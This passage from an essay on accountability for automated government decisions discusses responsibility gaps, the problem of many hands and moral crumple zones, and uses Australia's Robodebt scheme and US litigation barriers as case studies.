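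The consequences range from prison to a ruined reputation, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to press the minister. But Bovens argues that some consequence has to be possible, or the official is only supplying information. He doesn't count transparency as accountability either, since an agency can publish a document without having to defend it to anyone. The inventories of AI systems that American agencies publish are therefore useful to a forum but don't make anyone accountable.

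### What fails when nobody reasoned through the case

If a visa officer refuses an applicant because she thinks his employer's letter is forged, a court can ask why she thought so and decide whether she was reasonable, careless or prejudiced. If software produced the refusal and no official considered the case, nobody can state the reasons the government acted on. An engineer could explain the score, or a government lawyer could write a justification later, but neither account would describe anything an official thought about the applicant. The court can still reverse a wrong refusal, but it has no official's reasoning to judge.

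An official's signature on an automated decision may not help hold anyone accountable for it. Officers using Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target, and could have told an inquiry little more than that the target was male.

Somebody usually reasoned about the system, though. Commanders chose Lavender's threshold, and ICE staff removed release from the recommendations its detention tool could make. A forum can ask those people for their reasons, so it may be able to hold someone accountable for the rule even if nobody can explain the individual case. Scholars have given three main explanations for why this can fail too.

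### Three explanations

Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they knew enough about it and could control it. Matthias thought that nobody meets these conditions when software changes its own rules as it learns, because its makers can't predict what it will do and its operators can't control it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He rejected blaming the programmer, who may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, the commander, who couldn't control its choice, or the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

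Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in 1980, before modern AI. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible. Suppose an engineer loosens a matching threshold because analysts will review every match. A manager then cuts the review to save money, without knowing about the threshold, and a lawyer approves the system from a description written before either change. The police later arrest an innocent man because of a false match. The engineer, the manager and the lawyer each had some control and knowledge, but none of them knew enough to foresee the arrest.

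Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that software has the same problem. She added that people accept bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let companies own programs without accepting liability for them.

Madeleine Clare Elish's concept of the *moral crumple zone*, set out fully in 2019, describes how the human operator of an automated system can be wrongly blamed for events they had little control over. Elish argued that the operator can protect the system's reputation by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them with confusing readings.

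These accounts imply different findings from an inquiry with access to all the evidence. If there is a responsibility gap, the inquiry will find nobody who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If the problem is many hands, it will find many people who each knew about or controlled part of the process. If there is a moral crumple zone, it will find that the person blamed had less control than others who escaped blame. Many hands and crumple zones can easily occur together, since the person closest to the accident is the easiest to identify.

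### Whether the gap is real

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that giving up control can itself be blameworthy. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but that doesn't excuse him. The reply works well for security screening because the number of errors is predictable. The agency in the first airport example can't name the innocent travellers it will wrongly stop, but it knows that there will be about 1,000 of them, so it can't claim that the errors were unforeseeable.

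*Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, compares military robots to other engineered products. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate from a bridge or a drug. If the product is riskier than that limit, the people who made or approved it may be to blame. If it meets the standard and somebody still dies, perhaps nobody is to blame, and Simpson and Müller thought this could be acceptable. This argument is persuasive when the people at risk benefit from the product and had some say in the standard. Travellers on a secret watchlist had no say, and civilians in a war zone may get no benefit either.

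Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would guarantee that someone is accountable, but if that person made every reasonable check and the weapon still went wrong, punishing them would seem more like enforcing an agreement than blaming them for bad conduct.

It would be fairer to assign duties in advance. An agency could name the official who must choose the threshold, measure the error rate and approve each change to the rules. After a wrongful arrest, a court or parliament could ask whether she had done these things, so she would answer for her own conduct. This still wouldn't supply the missing reasons for the individual case, but it would make it harder for anyone involved to claim that someone else was in charge.

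### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and claimed that people had been overpaid welfare, is a good test of these accounts. Investigators have established in unusual detail who knew what and who decided what, although the scheme had nothing to do with security.

The Department of Human Services took each person's income from tax records, usually covering many months, and its software spread the total evenly over fortnights. It then compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. This averaging is accurate for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

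Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so her reports look false. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total, though she owes nothing.

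The software sent such people a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they didn't supply enough information by the deadline, it used the averages to calculate a debt. Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements that could be several years old.

Averaging annual income was unlawful as the sole basis for a debt because benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. An annual total doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight unless other evidence shows that their income was steady. Yet the government used this method to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, partly by taking money from tax refunds, bank accounts and later benefit payments.

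### What officials and ministers knew

People inside the government knew about the flaw. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) quotes the July 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services passed on advice to ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan. By March 3 they had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, stated that no new legislation was necessary and falsely claimed that income would be assessed as before. Cabinet approved it as part of a package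 that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that hears appeals against welfare decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to a court, whose ruling could have settled its legality for everyone. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal worked as a forum for individual debts, but it could not make anyone explain the scheme. The government conceded in a test case in November 2019.

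The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), it criticised Morrison for failing to look properly into averaging and rejected his evidence that officials had told him it was an established practice. It concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. The Goulburn Post reports that it also found that a later minister, Stuart Robert, had gone "well beyond" supporting government policy when he defended the scheme.

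### What happened to them

No single forum completed all of Bovens's steps for the whole scheme.

| Forum | Judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal, up to May 2017 | Averaging did not establish a debt, in about 29 cases | Relief for those people, while the scheme continued |
| Federal Court, 2021 | Debts based only on averaging were invalid | A$112 million from the government, which admitted no liability |
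| Royal Commission, 2023 | The scheme was neither fair nor legal | 56 recommendations, and referrals of individuals to other bodies |
| Public Service Commission, 2024 | Twelve current and former officials broke the code of conduct | Penalties no heavier than demotion, for current staff only |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 | Two of six people engaged in serious corrupt conduct | No referral to prosecutors |
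| Federal Court, 2026 | A second settlement was fair | Up to A$548.5 million more from the government |

In June 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) declined to investigate the robodebt referrals because an investigation "would not add value in the public interest" (The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). It reconsidered after its inspector criticised how its commissioner had handled a conflict of interest, and began investigating in April 2025.

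NACC (2026) announced in March that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services who were preparing the cabinet proposal. It also said that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the national ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. It said the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

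Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face trial on these findings. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that prosecutors couldn't use key admissions made during the investigation. When investigators can force people to answer questions, the law usually limits the use of those answers against them in a criminal court. A government that wants a full explanation may therefore have to accept less punishment. The explanation was probably more important here, because hundreds of thousands of people needed to know what had happened, but many victims would reasonably disagree.

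The scheme was meant to save money, but the government has promised to refund the A$751 million and has also agreed to pay up to A$660.5 million under the two settlements. Justice Beach thought it would not have been difficult to make the government liable for what its officials did, as employers normally are. Making the government liable compensates victims, but the money comes from taxpayers, including the victims, rather than from anyone who designed the scheme.

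### Which explanation fits

Robodebt gives little support to the idea of a responsibility gap. Anyone could have checked the arithmetic by hand, and government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began. Matthias was writing about software that learns, so Robodebt doesn't refute him. But it does show that there can be people in government who ought to answer for 433,000 debts even if no official considered most of them individually.

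The Robodebt case also shows that missing evidence can easily look like a gap in accountability. When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled again, for several times as much, so no court will test that claim at trial.

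The many-hands account fits much better, because two departments, several ministers, their lawyers and the cabinet all had a part in the decision. Morrison used this to defend himself after NACC cleared him, saying that "the departmental advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong" (quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*). SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that NACC also attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Yet he had signed a document in February 2015 that mentioned the need for legislation, so he had at least one good reason to ask what had happened to that requirement.

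Deception, as well as size, may explain why so many people failed to stop the scheme. If NACC is right, Withnell misled people who could have objected before it started, and Wilson misled a watchdog who could have exposed it in 2017. An inquiry into a failure involving many people should therefore examine both how much each person contributed and who kept information from the others.

The moral crumple zone may describe what happened to the recipients. The government had removed the employee who might have checked each debt, so the recipient was the only person left to check the software. A recipient who couldn't find an old payslip got the debt, and many people felt that the government had branded them cheats. The term doesn't fit the officials, because the findings concern senior people and not the staff who answered the telephones.

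American police cases look more like Elish's examples, because lawsuits name the detective who relied on a match but seldom the people who bought the software. The detective isn't always a scapegoat, though. If Osorio's account is right, Detective Kilmer could have looked for other evidence and told the judge about the face match. An officer whose commanders allow 20 seconds for each target has much less control, and blaming only that officer would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

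Robodebt also shows that assigning duties in advance can fail. Ministers and department heads already had a duty to act lawfully, but it didn't help when those below them gave false assurances. A narrower duty, such as attaching the lawyers' actual advice to every cabinet proposal, would be harder to evade. The Royal Commission also proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but it did not exist a year later, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions.

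### Whether secrecy would have stopped the inquiry

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme succeeded partly because it had the power to demand evidence. It issued 180 notices demanding documents and 200 demanding information. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence in hearings that the public could watch online.

The commission also needed a government willing to set it up. Labor did so in August 2022, three months after defeating the coalition that had run Robodebt, so it had little to lose from embarrassing the previous ministers. The commission also needed victims who knew they had been harmed. Each had received a demand for money, which some took to the tribunal and others to a lawyer.

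People stopped by a secret security screen rarely have that starting point, and can't easily find others affected by the same rule. Secrecy would probably have done the most damage by preventing the public pressure that led to an inquiry.

Secret evidence is a smaller obstacle once an inquiry exists. Canada held an inquiry into the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom American officials detained at a New York airport in 2002 and sent to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. The inquiry reviewed classified files and heard some witnesses in private. It reported in 2006 that Canadian police had given American agencies inaccurate information about him, including that he was an Islamic extremist, and that there was no evidence he was a threat. Canada apologised and paid him C$10.5 million. The United States refused to take part, so the inquiry could explain only Canada's part in the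 decision.

The NACC also questioned its witnesses in private, but it named them in a 445-page report. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article, complains that the private hearings kept the public from seeing the evidence exposed. Private hearings can protect a real secret, and even a welfare inquiry may want to avoid damaging a later prosecution. But in a security case they could make it much harder for victims to seek compensation. The Royal Commission could have reached the same conclusions about Robodebt while keeping the documents secret, but the victims' lawyers would then have had much less material for reopening the 2021 settlement.

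### Suing someone in the United States

Victims can seek accountability in court when no government wants an inquiry, but American law makes it difficult to get damages for a wrong automated decision. The difficulty depends on whom they sue.

State and local police are the easiest to sue. A federal civil rights law lets people sue them personally, but *qualified immunity* protects officers unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable officer would have known about. Courts often look for an earlier case with similar facts, which the first victims of a new technology don't have. A judge may also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law, leaving the next victim with no case to cite either. The problem is smaller when the complaint fits an old rule, such as the ban on arrest without probable cause, and in Kentucky the judge denied Kilmer immunity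 at this early stage.

No similar law covers federal officers. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed some damages claims against them in 1971 but has since become very reluctant to allow more. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it rejected a claim by an innkeeper who accused a Border Patrol agent of shoving him to the ground. The Court reasoned that Congress was better placed to decide whether to allow such claims, especially where border security was involved. Someone wrongly arrested because of a face match can therefore sue the arresting officer personally if the officer is a local detective, but probably not if the officer is an ICE agent.

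Several Muslim men alleged that FBI agents had put or kept them on the No Fly List because they refused to become informants. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a religious freedom law let the men seek damages from the agents. But in 2024 an appeals court found that the agents had qualified immunity, because the men hadn't told them that their objection to informing was religious. The agents therefore never had to defend the listings at a trial.

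A victim can sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, including for some false arrests. But the Act exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. Choosing a screening threshold or deciding to buy an app would probably be exempt, while an agent's treatment of one person is less likely to be. Claims can therefore focus on the conduct of the agent on the street rather than that of the people who designed the system, much as Elish would expect. Someone who wants a court order against the whole practice, rather than damages, also needs standing, which Illinois and Chicago lacked.

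Arar also sued in an American court. A federal appeals court dismissed his suit in 2009 without ruling on whether officials had treated him lawfully, because it thought Congress should decide whether to allow such claims. Government lawyers can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret, and some cases can't continue without that evidence.

The company that built the software may also have a defence. Since a 1988 Supreme Court case about a military helicopter, a contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if it followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. Courts disagree about how far this defence applies outside military equipment. If it covers screening software, the company can use it while the agency relies on its policy exemption.

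Confidentiality can also stop a victim from finding the fault. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Katyal argues that algorithms are hard to examine in court because companies own them, and that judges have too often refused defendants access to the source code behind evidence used to convict them. A judge can let the other side's experts study the program under an order not to disclose it, but an individual has to hire a lawyer to ask for that order and an expert to read the code. An agency could spare people some of the legal argument over access by buying screening software only if the contract lets courts and auditors examine it.
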